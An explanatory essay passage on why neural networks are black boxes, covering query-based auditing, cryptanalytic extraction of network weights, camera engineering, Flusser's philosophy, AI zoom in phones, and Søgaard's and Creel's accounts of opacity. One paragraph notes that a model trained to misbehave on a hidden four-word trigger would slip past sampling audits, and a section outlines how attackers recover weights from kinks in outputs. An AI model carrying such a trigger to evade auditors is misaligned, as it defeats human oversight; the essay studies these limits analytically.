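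Pomerleau had met the problem of Moore's lamp on a real road. A network that follows the road and one that follows the grass will steer alike wherever the road has grassy edges, so he could not have found out which one he had by driving only on such roads. In the lab he could choose the pictures himself, which is the great advantage of experimenting over watching. But he still had to suspect the grass, or try enough pictures to discover its effect by chance.

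In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) argues that networks like his "are not just black boxes". He describes a hidden neuron that responds to a road on the left of the picture and steers left. The network had only five hidden neurons, so he could examine each in turn.

### What an auditor can establish

Someone who checks a company's model over the internet usually has to work as Pomerleau did, but without access to the weights. They need only one bad answer to show that the model does something wrong. They can also test whether a detail matters, for instance by submitting the same loan application twice with only the applicant's sex changed.

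Showing that a model is safe is harder. Suppose an auditor takes 3,000 requests at random from those that real users send, and the model handles all of them properly. A model that failed once in 1,000 requests would have only about a 5 per cent chance of doing so well:

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

By testing a large enough sample of requests, an auditor can become fairly confident that a model's failure rate is below one in a thousand. A model that answers a million requests a day could still fail nearly a thousand times daily. The estimate also applies only to requests like those in the sample. If somebody has trained the model to misbehave when it receives a certain sequence of four words, an auditor with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has more than six quintillion sequences to try.

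Part of a network may also be inactive throughout a test. *Navigating the Deep* (2025), a paper on copying networks by querying them, points out that if a neuron stays off for every input considered, its outgoing weights don't affect the outputs. In the XOR network, h2 stays at 0 unless both inputs are on, so a tester who never turned both on would get the same outputs whether h2's outgoing weight was −2 or −200.

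An auditor also can't be certain from the answers alone that they all came from the same model. A company can replace the model behind a web page overnight, and the auditor could rule this out only by trusting the company's assurance or getting access to its computers. Fields derives the same limit for physical systems in general from Moore's theorem.

### Getting the weights back

People can sometimes recover a network's weights by querying it. This is possible because, unlike Ashby's experimenter, they know that the box contains a neural network of a certain type. In the same way, anyone who knows that a 100-ohm box holds two equal resistors in series can work out that each is 50 ohms. According to *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), the mathematician Charles Fefferman showed that, under suitable assumptions, a network's weights can be reconstructed from exact knowledge of the function it computes.

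Nobody has a list of a network's outputs for every possible input, so practical methods look for the places that give most away. Many of them rely on the kinks that max(0, …) puts in the output. Take the XOR network again, hold x2 at 0 and slowly raise x1. The output stays at 0 while x1 is negative, climbs to 1 as x1 goes from 0 to 1, and then falls. Each bend marks a point where a neuron switches on. To measure a bend, an attacker asks for three outputs close together and calculates:

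(output one step above + output one step below − 2 × output at the point) ÷ step

On a straight stretch, this comes to 0. At x1 = 1, with a step of 0.1, the three outputs are 0.9, 0.9 and 1, and the result is −2, which is the weight from h2 to the output. (Strictly, it is that weight times the size of the weight from x1 to h2, which happens to be 1. Doubling everything that goes into h2 and halving what comes out would leave every answer the same, so no query can settle how the two share the total.)

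An attacker can work out a neuron's incoming weights by measuring bends in several directions. These measurements don't determine the weights' overall scale or sign, and finding the sign takes a separate step. After recovering one layer, the attacker removes its effect and starts on the next. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the problem back to 1991 and credit Nicholas Carlini and colleagues with a 2020 method that works for any number of layers.

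That method required knowing in advance how many layers the network had and how many neurons were in each. Shen and colleagues work without this information. They guess that a layer has one neuron, then add one at a time, checking for signs that the guess is wrong. If the guess is three neurons too high, for example, the weights they recover for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. Their method is for fairly simple networks, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Other researchers have moved on to the convolutional networks common in image recognition, and *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) lists several attacks on them from 2026.

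Some attacks work even when the network outputs only a label, such as "dog" or "cat". *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes copies of networks that recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals more than 98 per cent of the time. These networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, which makes them far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

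*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) warns that a copy's agreement with the original on a test set does not show that anyone has recovered the original's weights. A copy with nearly all the right weights may also behave badly. *Navigating the Deep* notes that recovering 99 per cent of the weights does not generally make a copy correct on 99 per cent of inputs, because some weights matter much more than others.

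If an attacker recovered every weight of a large model, they would have solved what Bunge calls the explanation problem, because they would know what system had produced the answers. But they would have only what anyone can get by downloading a published model, which is a file of numbers that nobody can explain. Pomerleau had all his network's weights from the start, and he still needed the pictures to find out about the grass.

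## Why is a camera not a black box to the people who build it?

Camera engineers can usually calculate what a camera will do before it is built, because they know what each part does to the light or the signal and what it passes to the next part. Pomerleau, by contrast, had to experiment on his network to find out what it was doing.

### From the lens to the sensor

Light from the scene enters the lens, and each glass surface bends it by an amount that depends on the angle of the ray and the type of glass. Designers shape the glass so that all the rays from one point in the scene meet again at one point behind the lens. For a simple lens, a short formula gives the place where they meet:

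1/f = 1/u + 1/v

Here f is the focal length of the lens, u is the distance from the lens to the subject, and v is the distance from the lens to the sharp image. If a 50 mm lens is to focus on someone 2 m away, 1/v is 1/50 − 1/2,000, or 0.0195, and v is 51.28 mm. The lens therefore has to sit 51.28 mm from the sensor, 1.28 mm further forward than for a distant mountain. (Real lenses contain several pieces of glass, so engineers measure from a reference plane that they calculate for the whole set.)

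The aperture is an adjustable hole that narrows the beam. Its f-number is the focal length divided by the width of the hole, so at f/8 a 50 mm lens has a hole 6.25 mm wide. A narrower hole makes things at the wrong distance look sharper. With the lens focused at 2 m, each point on a person 3 m away spreads into a disc about 53 micrometres wide at f/8, and half as wide at f/16. But light also spreads out when it passes through a hole, an effect known as diffraction, and it spreads more if the hole is small. Even a perfect lens turns a point of light into a spot with a width of

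2.44 × wavelength × f-number

For green light, with a wavelength of 0.55 micrometres, the diffraction spot at f/8 is 2.44 × 0.55 × 8, or about 10.7 micrometres wide. If the sensor's pixels are 5 micrometres wide, the spot is about two pixels wide, and someone who shoots at f/8 will gain little from a sensor with smaller pixels.

The aperture lets through a steady beam of light, and the shutter admits that beam for a fixed length of time, so halving the time halves the light.

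The last thing in front of the sensor is a layer of colour filters. A pixel responds to light of any colour, and its signal doesn't show which colour it received, so in most cameras each pixel has a red, green or blue filter that lets through only that part of the spectrum. Half the filters are green, because people see fine detail best in green.

### From photons to a picture

Light arrives in separate packets called photons, and engineers can work out how many will reach a pixel. The European Machine Vision Association's *EMVA Standard 1288 Release 4.0 Linear* (2021), a set of rules for testing industrial cameras, contains the formula:

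photons = 50.34 × pixel area × exposure time × wavelength × light intensity

with the area in square micrometres, the time in milliseconds, the wavelength in micrometres and the intensity in microwatts per square centimetre. Green light with an intensity of 1.445, falling for 10 milliseconds on a pixel 5 micrometres square, delivers about 10,000 photons.

A photon that hits the silicon sensor can knock an electron loose. The share of photons that do so is the quantum efficiency. At 60 per cent, 10,000 photons free 6,000 electrons, which collect in the pixel until the exposure ends.

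The camera then converts this charge into a voltage, the amplifier makes the voltage larger, and the digitiser rounds it to a whole number. Engineers describe these steps with one figure, the gain, measured in digital units per electron. With a gain of 0.1, the 6,000 electrons are recorded as 600. A 12-bit digitiser has 4,096 levels, so at this gain it reaches its maximum at about 41,000 electrons, and anything brighter is recorded as white.

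The image processor receives a grid of such numbers, each for a single colour. Its program works out the two colours missing at each pixel. The simplest way to find the green value at a red pixel is to average the four green neighbours, so 580, 600, 610 and 610 give 600. The program also adjusts the colours so that white paper looks white under a yellow lamp. It smooths out noise, sharpens edges and compresses the result into a file. Averaging works badly on patterns about as fine as the pixels. Woven cloth can therefore come out with coloured stripes, and the programmers know why because they chose to average.

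### The noise formula

A pixel that collects an average of 6,000 electrons per exposure will vary from one exposure to the next because photons arrive at random. For random arrivals of this kind, the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the variation, is the square root of the average count. The square root of 6,000 is about 77, so roughly two thirds of the exposures will fall between 5,923 and 6,077 electrons. Engineers can't eliminate this variation by improving the camera, because it comes from the light itself.

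The camera's electronics add an error of their own, the read noise. When independent errors combine, their variances add:

total variance = (read noise)² + number of electrons

Suppose the read noise is 5 electrons. At a signal of 6,000 electrons, the total variance is 25 + 6,000, so the noise is the square root of 6,025, or 77.6 electrons, and the electronics add almost nothing to it. With a hundredth of the light, the signal is 60 electrons and the noise is the square root of 85, or 9.2. The ratio of signal to noise has fallen from 77 to 6.5, which is why photographs taken at night look grainy. Turning up the amplifier does little to help, because it enlarges the signal and the noise together.

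Makers can't count the electrons in a pixel directly, so they infer the number from the noise. Under the standard, the engineers take the lens off, point the sensor at an evenly lit disc, and take two pictures at each of at least 50 exposure levels. They need two because some pixels are always slightly more sensitive than others. Subtracting one picture from the other removes these fixed differences and leaves only the random ones. The variance of the random noise in a single picture is half the variance of the result. The engineers then plot this halved variance against the average signal.

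The European Machine Vision Association tried out its method on a simulated camera with a gain of 0.1 and a read noise of 30 electrons. By the formula, two points on that camera's plot would be:

| Average signal, less the dark level | Variance |
|---|---|
| 300 | 39.08 |
| 600 | 69.08 |

An engineer who didn't know the gain or the read noise could recover both. The variance rises by 30 while the signal rises by 300, so the gain is the slope, 0.1. A signal of 600 therefore stands for 6,000 electrons. Extending the line back to a signal of zero leaves a variance of 9.08, of which 0.08 comes from rounding in the digitiser. Dividing the remaining 9 by the gain squared gives 900, the square of the read noise, so the read noise is 30 electrons. A calibrated light meter in the sensor's place gives the number of photons, and hence the quantum efficiency, though such meters are typically accurate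 only to 3 to 5 per cent.

So the engineer has found three facts about the inside of a camera from its inputs and outputs. This works only because the engineer already knows how the inside is arranged, which is also true of recovering a network's weights by querying it. The standard includes a warning that the results mean nothing for a camera that doesn't fit the assumed model, such as one that smooths its pictures before anyone can measure them.

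A second version of the test covers such cameras. In the European Machine Vision Association's *EMVA Standard 1288 Release 4.0 General* (2021), the tester assumes nothing about what happens between the light and the numbers: "The model is a true black box." The tester can still measure how the output rises with the light, and how small a difference in brightness the camera can detect. But the tester can't determine the gain or the quantum efficiency, and so can't tell whether the silicon or the electronics is to blame for a poor result. According to *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras*, a growing number of cameras no longer fit the simple model. These cameras are black boxes to the tester, or for convenience, as Winner would put it, but the engineers who programmed the smoothing know what it does.

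### What the engineers know

Each part of a camera has a specification, and makers check the finished product against specifications too. Baumer's *EMVA 1288 Summary Sheet* (2017), for example, covers a single industrial camera, identified by its serial number. A maker may publish typical values, values for one item or guaranteed values, but must say which.

The engineers also know how the parts connect. Each part's output is the next part's input, and the designers of both parts measure it in the same units, so they can work out the effect of a change without rebuilding the camera. For example, a sensor with a quantum efficiency of 80 per cent instead of 60 would turn the same 10,000 photons into 8,000 electrons, with a noise of about 90 electrons, and would not require a different lens.

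This lets them predict what will happen in conditions nobody has tried. A lens designer can work out where a 50 mm lens has to go to focus at 2.37 m without having tried that distance. Ashby's experimenter, by contrast, never saw what control position β did when the dial showed g, and had no way to work it out. Engineers' predictions do have limits, such as the point at which a pixel is full, but they can generally say where those limits are.

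Camera makers don't know everything about their cameras. For example, heat frees electrons in the sensor even in complete darkness. The previous release of the standard had a formula in which this effect doubled with every fixed rise in temperature. Many modern sensors no longer follow it, so the current release has no formula, and makers publish their measurements instead. They have a measured curve for this effect but no general rule, though they still know which part it comes from and what it does to the picture.

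When something goes wrong, engineers can usually trace it to a part. A single pixel that is bright in every picture is a defect in the sensor. Vertical stripes suggest a problem in the circuits that read out the sensor column by column, and the standard has a calculation that separates variation between columns from variation between rows and single pixels. If the corners are dark, an engineer can change the lens and see whether they stay dark.

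No single person knows all this. Toister (2020), in *Horizontal Against Vertical*, notes that some people design a camera's architecture, others build the hardware and others write the software. They can work separately because each needs to know only a few things about the others' parts. For instance, many sensors have a tiny lens over every pixel, and near the edge of the sensor these may sit slightly off centre to catch light arriving at an angle. The sensor's designers need to know that angle but not how the camera's main lens produces it, so they can treat the main lens as a black box.

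### Flusser's camera

The best-known argument that a camera *is* a black box comes from the philosopher Vilém Flusser, who published a short book on photography in German in 1983 and his own English version the next year. In *Für eine Philosophy of Caixa Preta*, a history of the book's editions, Lenot reports that the 1985 Brazilian edition is titled "Philosophy of the Black Box" and that Flusser much preferred this title to the original. In a new preface, Flusser described photography as a pretext for discussing what he called apparatus.

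In *Towards A Philosophy of Photography*, Flusser describes the camera as a device that works according to a program. The program contains every picture the camera could take, and the photographer is like a chess player looking for moves that nobody has made yet. The game would soon be over if photographers could get through all the pictures, so the program has to contain more than they can exhaust: "A well-programmed camera can never be wholly seen through by any photographer". Photographers know what to put into the camera and how to get a picture out, but not what happens in between. They feel free because the camera does what they want, but they can choose only among the things it was made to do. Flusser therefore concludes that the inside of the camera, which they can't see, has power over them.

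Knowing how a camera works doesn't require knowing every picture it could take. A sensor with a million pixels and 256 levels of grey can produce 256 to the power of a million different pictures, and nobody will ever see more than a tiny fraction of them. But the designers know how the camera would produce any one of them, just as a person can know the rules of chess without knowing every game.

Flusser is right that the camera is opaque to most photographers, but it isn't opaque to the people who build it, and his own text supports this distinction. He calls the camera "relatively simple and transparent" and writes that the photographic industry programmed it, so somebody must have known the program. He would probably reply that the industry's programmers serve a larger program, that of the industrial complex, which serves a larger one still. That may well be true of what cameras are for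 and who profits from them, but an engineer with no say in such matters can still calculate where the lens goes.

A photographer can also become a builder. Lenot points out that Flusser's English version mentions photographers who make their own cameras, which the German one did not. Toister describes the artist Aïm Deüelle Lüski, who has worked with pinhole cameras since 1977 and makes a new one for every shoot, opening the holes with a dental drill. In some of them the film lies flat, so the edge near the hole gets more light than the far edge. The pictures are strange and blurred, but he can explain how they got that way better than most photographers can explain their own pictures. He still buys his film, though, and other people designed its chemistry.

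Several writers have recently applied Flusser's idea to AI. In *Flusser on Artificial Intelligence*, Tratnik compares Flusser's photographer to people who use chatbots and image generators, since both rely on results without knowing how the machine produced them. The comparison fits these users well. Tratnik adds that neural networks are hard to interpret "even by their creators", but this was not true of Flusser's camera, because the people who wrote its program could read it.

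Chefalo and Aubry, in *The Non-deterministic Apparatus*, call both cameras and image generators black boxes but distinguish them by what goes in. A camera works on light from one place at one moment, while a generator works from words and from statistical patterns in billions of earlier pictures. Their main example is the phone camera, which does some of both.

### Neural networks inside phone cameras

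Chefalo and Aubry write that with a recent Samsung phone, "one can no longer photograph the real moon". They base this on Samsung's own account of Scene Optimizer, a feature that recognises what is in a picture and adjusts it. In March 2023, PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* reported a test of one of these phones, the Galaxy S23 Ultra, by a Reddit user called ibreakphotos, who suspected that its moon pictures were too good. According to BGR's *Samsung Accused Of Faking Galaxy S23 Ultra's Amazing Moon Photos*, the user shrank a photograph of the moon to 170 × 170 pixels, blurred it until the detail was gone, and displayed it on a monitor. When the user photographed the monitor from across a dark room, the phone produced a moon with craters.

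Phones often combine several exposures to bring out detail that no single one shows clearly. Tom's Guide's *Samsung responds to fake moon photo accusations* quotes the user's argument that this could not explain the craters, because every exposure was of the same blurred picture. By this reasoning, the detail must have come from a neural network trained on other pictures of the moon.

Samsung (2023) confirmed within days that its phones recognise the moon and apply a "detail enhancement engine", and its later support page mentions deep learning and says how to turn the feature off. However, TechRadar's *Samsung denies that its S23 Ultra Space Zoom moon photos are fake* reports a statement in which the company denied laying any other image over the photograph. Both sides could be right, because a network doesn't need a stored photograph to paste in. Its weights may turn a grey smudge into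 something with the texture of craters. The test is also less certain than its fame suggests. Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?* reports that more than half a dozen people there tried to repeat it with the same blurred image, and at best their results were slightly sharper than the original.

The Pixel 10 Pro is a clearer case, because Google itself says that the phone adds detail. Its longest lens magnifies five times, but the phone can zoom up to 100 times. At that setting it can use only a twentieth of the image's width and a twentieth of its height, or about 120,000 of the sensor's 48 million pixels. A diffusion model, a neural network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones, then produces the finished photograph. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* says that the model starts from the shapes and colours in the image and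 "fills in the rest of the missing information", including details that the sensor could not have captured.

The zoom model sometimes fills in details wrongly. Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos* compared the phone's picture of the moon with one from a telescope and found that many craters looked convincing but were not entirely accurate. PhoneArena reported on a user whose zoomed picture contained text that had nothing to do with the original. In a test by Android Authority, the model left a stain on a hotel wall mostly unchanged but had trouble with logos and small lettering. Android Authority separately reported that Google does not use the model on people.

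In *Google pixel 10 pro res zoom ai*, a copy of an article from The Verge, Pixel camera product manager Isaac Reynolds says, "Generative AI is just a different algorithm with different artifacts." Cameras were indeed making up pixels long before they contained neural networks. Two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital photograph are estimates from neighbouring pixels. But when averaging those neighbours puts coloured stripes on a woven jacket, a programmer can identify the step that caused them and work out which other fabrics will have the same problem.

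In the Pixel, only the trained network in the image processing has become opaque to its makers. The lens, the sensor and the digitiser work as they did before, and the engineers know which data go into the network and when the phone uses it. If a shop sign in the finished picture has the wrong letters, they can compare the picture before and after the network processes it and show that the network introduced the error, but they generally can't find the reason in its weights. They can retrain the network with more pictures of signs, but they have to test it to see whether that helped.

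## Why can the makers of a neural network not read what it has learned?

The makers of a neural network chose its layers and training rule, and they can look up any weight and repeat any calculation. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) therefore calls deep networks "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense, but adds that people generally can't connect the numbers with the network's subject matter.

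A weight of 0.37 between two hidden neurons usually doesn't correspond to anything an engineer has a name for. In a grey-box model of a heated room, by contrast, one number represents how fast heat escapes through the walls.

### Following a program without checking it

The number of calculations doesn't explain why the weights are so hard to read. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) discusses a 1977 proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 graphs, which are diagrams of dots joined by lines, and had a computer check them all. The checking took more than a month, and no human could go through every step.

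Appel and Haken, however, had written the checking method themselves. At any moment they could in principle have said which graph the computer was checking and how far it had got in looking for a way to colour it, just as they could have if they were doing the work by hand.

Duede and Davey then imagine a mathematician who trains a neural network on graphs that can be coloured with four colours and graphs that need more. The network has never made a mistake, and within about a minute it classifies all 1,834 graphs as four-colourable. The mathematician may know which graph the network is working on at a given moment, but not how the network classifies it. Like Appel and Haken's program, the network does far too many calculations to check by hand. Unlike Appel and Haken, the network's makers cannot say what its calculations are for.

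The training procedure isn't mysterious either. Duede and Davey point out that students in a first machine learning course often have to program it themselves.

### Three things to know about a program

Müller starts from Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity. Humphreys also gives a stronger version in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), where a process is *essentially* opaque to people if their nature makes it impossible for them to know everything relevant about it. He was writing about computer simulations, which he thought were too fast and complex for any person or group to follow. He contrasts this with science that a team divides up because no one person can understand all of it.

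Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that speed can't be the problem. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer happens too fast for anyone to watch, but a programmer can read the code and the log afterwards. Creel also doubts that checking each step would always help, because a person could do that and still not see how the steps together produce the result.

Humphreys quotes an example of this from the physicist Steven Weinberg. If a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce a mountain of tape, and it is hard to see how anyone would find the water's temperature or turbulence in it. Physicists already had the idea of temperature and know how to calculate it from the speeds of molecules, but people who study a trained network often don't know what to calculate.

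Creel distinguishes three things that a person might know about a program: its algorithm, or general method; how the code carries out that method; and what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. A person can know one without the others. For example, cosmic rays can change stored data in telescopes carried by balloons, and nobody could discover this by reading the algorithm or the code.

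Creel notes that a neural network involves two algorithms. The makers wrote the first, which adjusts the weights during training. The second is whatever method the finished weights carry out. In the small XOR network, that method is "count the inputs that are on, and subtract two if both are", but for a large network nobody can generally describe the method in such a sentence.

A programmer who doesn't understand a piece of ordinary software as a whole can draw a diagram of its parts and see what each contributes. Creel thinks this fails for deep networks because the parts are so small, simple and numerous. One could trace a picture through a diagram of all the neurons and still not know why the network chose that picture's label or how much any neuron contributed to the choice.

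### How it learned and what it learned

Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* discusses a related distinction by the philosopher Florian Boge. *How-opacity* concerns how a network changes in response to data, while *what-opacity* concerns what it has learned from them. For example, Pomerleau could have recorded every change to every weight in his driving network while he steered the Humvee, and he still could not have told from that record that the network was learning to follow the grass.

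Duede describes mathematicians who faced the same problem with knots. To a mathematician, a knot is a closed loop in space, with both geometric and algebraic properties. The mathematicians suspected that the two were linked, so they trained a network to predict an algebraic property, called the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so there was evidently some link, but they couldn't tell from the network's success what it was.

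The researchers then measured how strongly the network's error depended on each geometric property, and three stood out. Mathematicians used these three to work out a conjecture involving a new quantity they called the natural slope. Duede argues that the network's opacity did no harm here, because a mathematical proof doesn't depend on where the idea came from. The researchers could learn from the network which inputs mattered, but they had to supply the formula themselves.

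### Søgaard's test

Writers have blamed the opacity of neural networks on several properties, and Søgaard asks which of them is enough to cause it. He is asking about inference-opacity, which concerns why a trained network gives the outputs it does.

To test what makes a network opaque, Søgaard takes a small model that everyone can understand, adds one property, and asks whether people can still understand it. He argues that removing a property from an opaque network to see whether it becomes clear wouldn't work if opacity had two causes. Similarly, shortening a book's sentences won't make it easy to read if its subject is also hard.

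He uses two kinds of model. A decision tree is a series of if-then questions. His example labels red cylinders and blue boxes 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders 0. (This is XOR again, since an object gets a 1 if it is red or a box but not both.)

The other kind, a naive Bayes classifier, compares probabilities. In his example, the labels 1 and 0 are equally common. Nine tenths of the objects labelled 1 are boxes, as are half of those labelled 0. A new box is more likely to be a 1, by 0.9 to 0.5, and a new cylinder is more likely to be a 0, by 0.5 to 0.1. When there are several clues, the classifier multiplies their probabilities.

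Søgaard first imagines models such as decision trees and Naive Bayes with a million or a billion numbers in them. A decision tree with thousands of nested questions would lose most readers. Naive Bayes treats each clue separately, so a reader can follow it when there are only a few clues. Suppose it sorts film reviews into positive and negative. If a short review has four positive words and two negative ones, we can say that the four outweighed the two. As reviews get longer, the number of words that matter soon exceeds what anyone can keep in mind, and Søgaard concludes that size alone has made the model opaque.

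**Continuity.** A network's numbers can take any value, such as 0.37. This alone doesn't make it hard to understand, though some writers think people reason better about yes and no. Naive Bayes also uses such numbers, and people can follow a small naive Bayes model. They can also follow a decision tree that tests whether somebody is taller than a certain height, and photographers use the lens formula, which is continuous too. Søgaard concludes that restricting a network's weights to two values, as some engineers do to save memory, won't make it transparent.

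**Nonlinearity.** In a linear model, a given change in an input always has the same effect on the output. The function max(0, …) breaks this rule, but Søgaard points out that simple income taxes break it in the same way, since people pay nothing until they earn a certain amount. To show that two such steps in a row are still manageable, he gives this example:

if x is more than 30, f = 3x + 4; otherwise f = x

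if f is more than 15, g = 4f + 3; otherwise g = x

With a little work, a reader can find that g is x when x is 15 or less, 4x + 3 when x is between 15 and 30, and 12x + 19 when x is above 30. Most people could not follow a long chain of such steps, but Søgaard says the difficulty would then come from the chain's length, which is a kind of size.

Søgaard uses **instrumentality** to mean that nobody has assigned a meaning to the hidden neurons. He argues that this need not make a model hard to understand, because scientists often combine several quantities into one. Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is itself volume times density. A small decision tree that used mass would be no harder to follow than one that used volume and density. He also notes that people in the field count clustering programs as transparent, even though the clusters may not correspond to anything in the world.

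Søgaard finds that only one of these four properties, size, is sufficient for inference-opacity. (A fifth, training on small batches of data in a particular order, matters for training-opacity.) He admits that he can't prove there is no other cause, since he would have to examine every possible candidate. But he has found no small model that experts could not read, and proposes as a bold hypothesis that there are none.

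Søgaard also concludes that deep networks are not special in being opaque, contrary to Boge's claim that what-opacity is unique to them. He lists five other learning methods that can be large, have parts without assigned meanings and learn from data bit by bit. One is the online random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees and updates them as data arrive. If deep networks are hard to read because they are large, large models built with these methods will be hard to read too.

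### Can an enormous model still be readable?

Søgaard's verdict on size is open to question. Suppose the word "superb" appears in 3 per cent of positive reviews and 1 per cent of negative ones. For a naive Bayes classifier, finding it in a review triples the odds that the review is positive. The classifier might have a million such numbers, one for each word or phrase, but each would still mean something. An expert could look up any of them, rank them by importance, and say exactly how the odds would change if the writer had left out "superb".

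If understanding requires holding the full reason for a long review's label in your head, Søgaard is right, because nobody could do that. But a million weights in a deep network are much harder to understand, because an expert who looks up a single one learns almost nothing.

The philosopher John Zerilli calls a model *fathomable* if a person can take it in all at once, and *intelligible* if a person can at least inspect it piece by piece. Zerilli thought that a large model stays intelligible as long as it is linear. Søgaard objects that nonlinear rules can be easy to understand, such as one that reports "confident" if a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. Søgaard is right about linearity, but the distinction between fathomable and intelligible models is still useful if we ask whether the pieces mean anything.

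The example of mass has a similar weakness. Physicists defined and named mass before anyone put it in a decision tree, so the part it adds to the tree already has a meaning. A fairer test would use something like 0.4 × height − 1.3 × age + 0.2 × shoe size. In a small tree we could still see what this quantity depends on, as Søgaard would no doubt say, but we might have no idea why anyone would want to know it. With ten thousand terms instead of three, we couldn't even see what it depends on.

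This suggests that the opacity comes from the combination of size and parts without assigned meanings. Søgaard's test can't easily detect a combined effect because it adds one property at a time. He considers the objection that deep networks are large, continuous, nonlinear and so on all at once, and replies that some networks lack one or more of these properties. He also says that a small online random forest is readable even though its parts have no assigned meanings. That shows that a lack of assigned meanings isn't enough by itself to make a model opaque, but it leaves open whether a large model would be less opaque if its parts had meanings.

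Duede and Davey list more causes than Søgaard. They blame the number of dimensions, the nonlinearity, and the way training sets the weights automatically, in response to errors and partly at random. They don't test these causes separately, but the last one points to something missing from Søgaard's list, which is that nobody designed what the weights do.

### Three billion transistors

Computer chips are a good test of whether design matters. Intel's i9-9900K processor has more than 3 billion transistors, according to *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020). That is more than the number of weights in many neural networks. No engineer could keep track of all the transistors, but engineers can still explain what the processor's parts do and why it gives the results it does.

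They can do this because they built it in levels. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes the levels of a much older chip. At the top, the processor fetches an instruction from memory, such as "add these two numbers", and a decoder turns it into signals that switch on the right circuits. The circuit for adding contains smaller circuits that each add a pair of binary digits. These smaller circuits are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

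The circuit that adds two binary digits has a simple specification:

| First digit | Second digit | Result | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The result column is XOR again, so part of this circuit does the same job as the network with nine weights. To add longer numbers, an engineer can chain several of these circuits, each with a third input for the carry, without having to think about transistors anymore.

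Levels like these make size much less of a problem. If every part consisted of ten parts from the level below, ten levels would be enough for 10 billion transistors, and nobody would have to think about more than ten parts at once. Real chips are less tidy, but the principle is the same. A neural network's layers don't help in this way, because nobody has written a table like the one above for each layer or group of neurons.

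### Studying a chip without its plans

Jonas and Kording wanted to know how well neuroscientists' methods work. This is hard to judge with a brain because nobody knows the right answers to check the results against, so they tried the methods on a chip, the MOS 6502. This processor from the 1970s ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already dissolved the packaging of several of these chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced 3,510 transistors and the connections between them. They then used this information to build a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

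Jonas and Kording weren't the first to think of testing neuroscience on a computer. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes an imaginary researcher who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and works out that the ones with no picture all have a broken video card. Jonas and Kording ran real experiments, using three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviors".

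The researchers had far more complete data than neuroscientists can get from a brain. They knew every connection, could record every transistor at every moment, and could disable any one of them and run the simulation again. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

First, they disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the game still got as far as drawing its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one, while the rest made no difference. Each of the 186 helps perform a simple operation, such as adding, that the game needs before it can draw its first picture, but none has anything to do with that game in particular. A neuroscientist who found brain cells like these might mistakenly conclude that one was a *Donkey Kong* cell.

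Next, they looked for transistors whose activity depended on the brightness of the last dot on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for brain cells that respond to light. They found a few that depended on it strongly, but they knew what these transistors did, and none had a function directly related to brightness.

Other methods did a little better. One tests whether past activity in one part of the chip helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of the chip's sums. But for *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that indicates whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it. These patterns reflect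 real features of the chip, but they don't explain how it runs a game.

Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting structure but fell well short of an explanation that would satisfy an engineer. More data wouldn't have helped, since they already had nearly all the data possible. They noted that artificial neural networks, which people also built, were proving hard to understand too.

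Several neuroscientists thought this was unfair to their field. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls the comparison between chip and brain "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in how they respond to the same situation and have a lot of spare capacity, while a chip is supposed to do the same thing every time. These differences are real, but they should make the chip easier to study, and the methods still failed on it.

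Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University makes a better objection in Communications of the ACM. He agrees with the general point, but says the failure of one group of neuroscientists doesn't mean a whole field would fail after decades of developing tools for the job. The experiment covered a handful of standard methods and only the first moments of three games. Jonas and Kording don't claim more than this. They write that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, though not with "the approaches they are currently taking".

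### Size or design?

The experiment comes close to running Søgaard's test on design. Students of electrical engineering, who learn how such chips work, can understand the chip, but standard methods of analysis, applied to a complete record of its wiring and activity, did not produce that understanding. The chip has 3,510 transistors whether or not anyone has the plans, so size alone can't account for the difference.

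Søgaard could reply that 3,510 transistors are already too many for anyone to think about at once, so his hypothesis about small models survives. But he also contrasts today's huge networks with older spam filters, which he describes as having hundreds or thousands of parameters. If a few thousand parts are too many, those filters were opaque as well.

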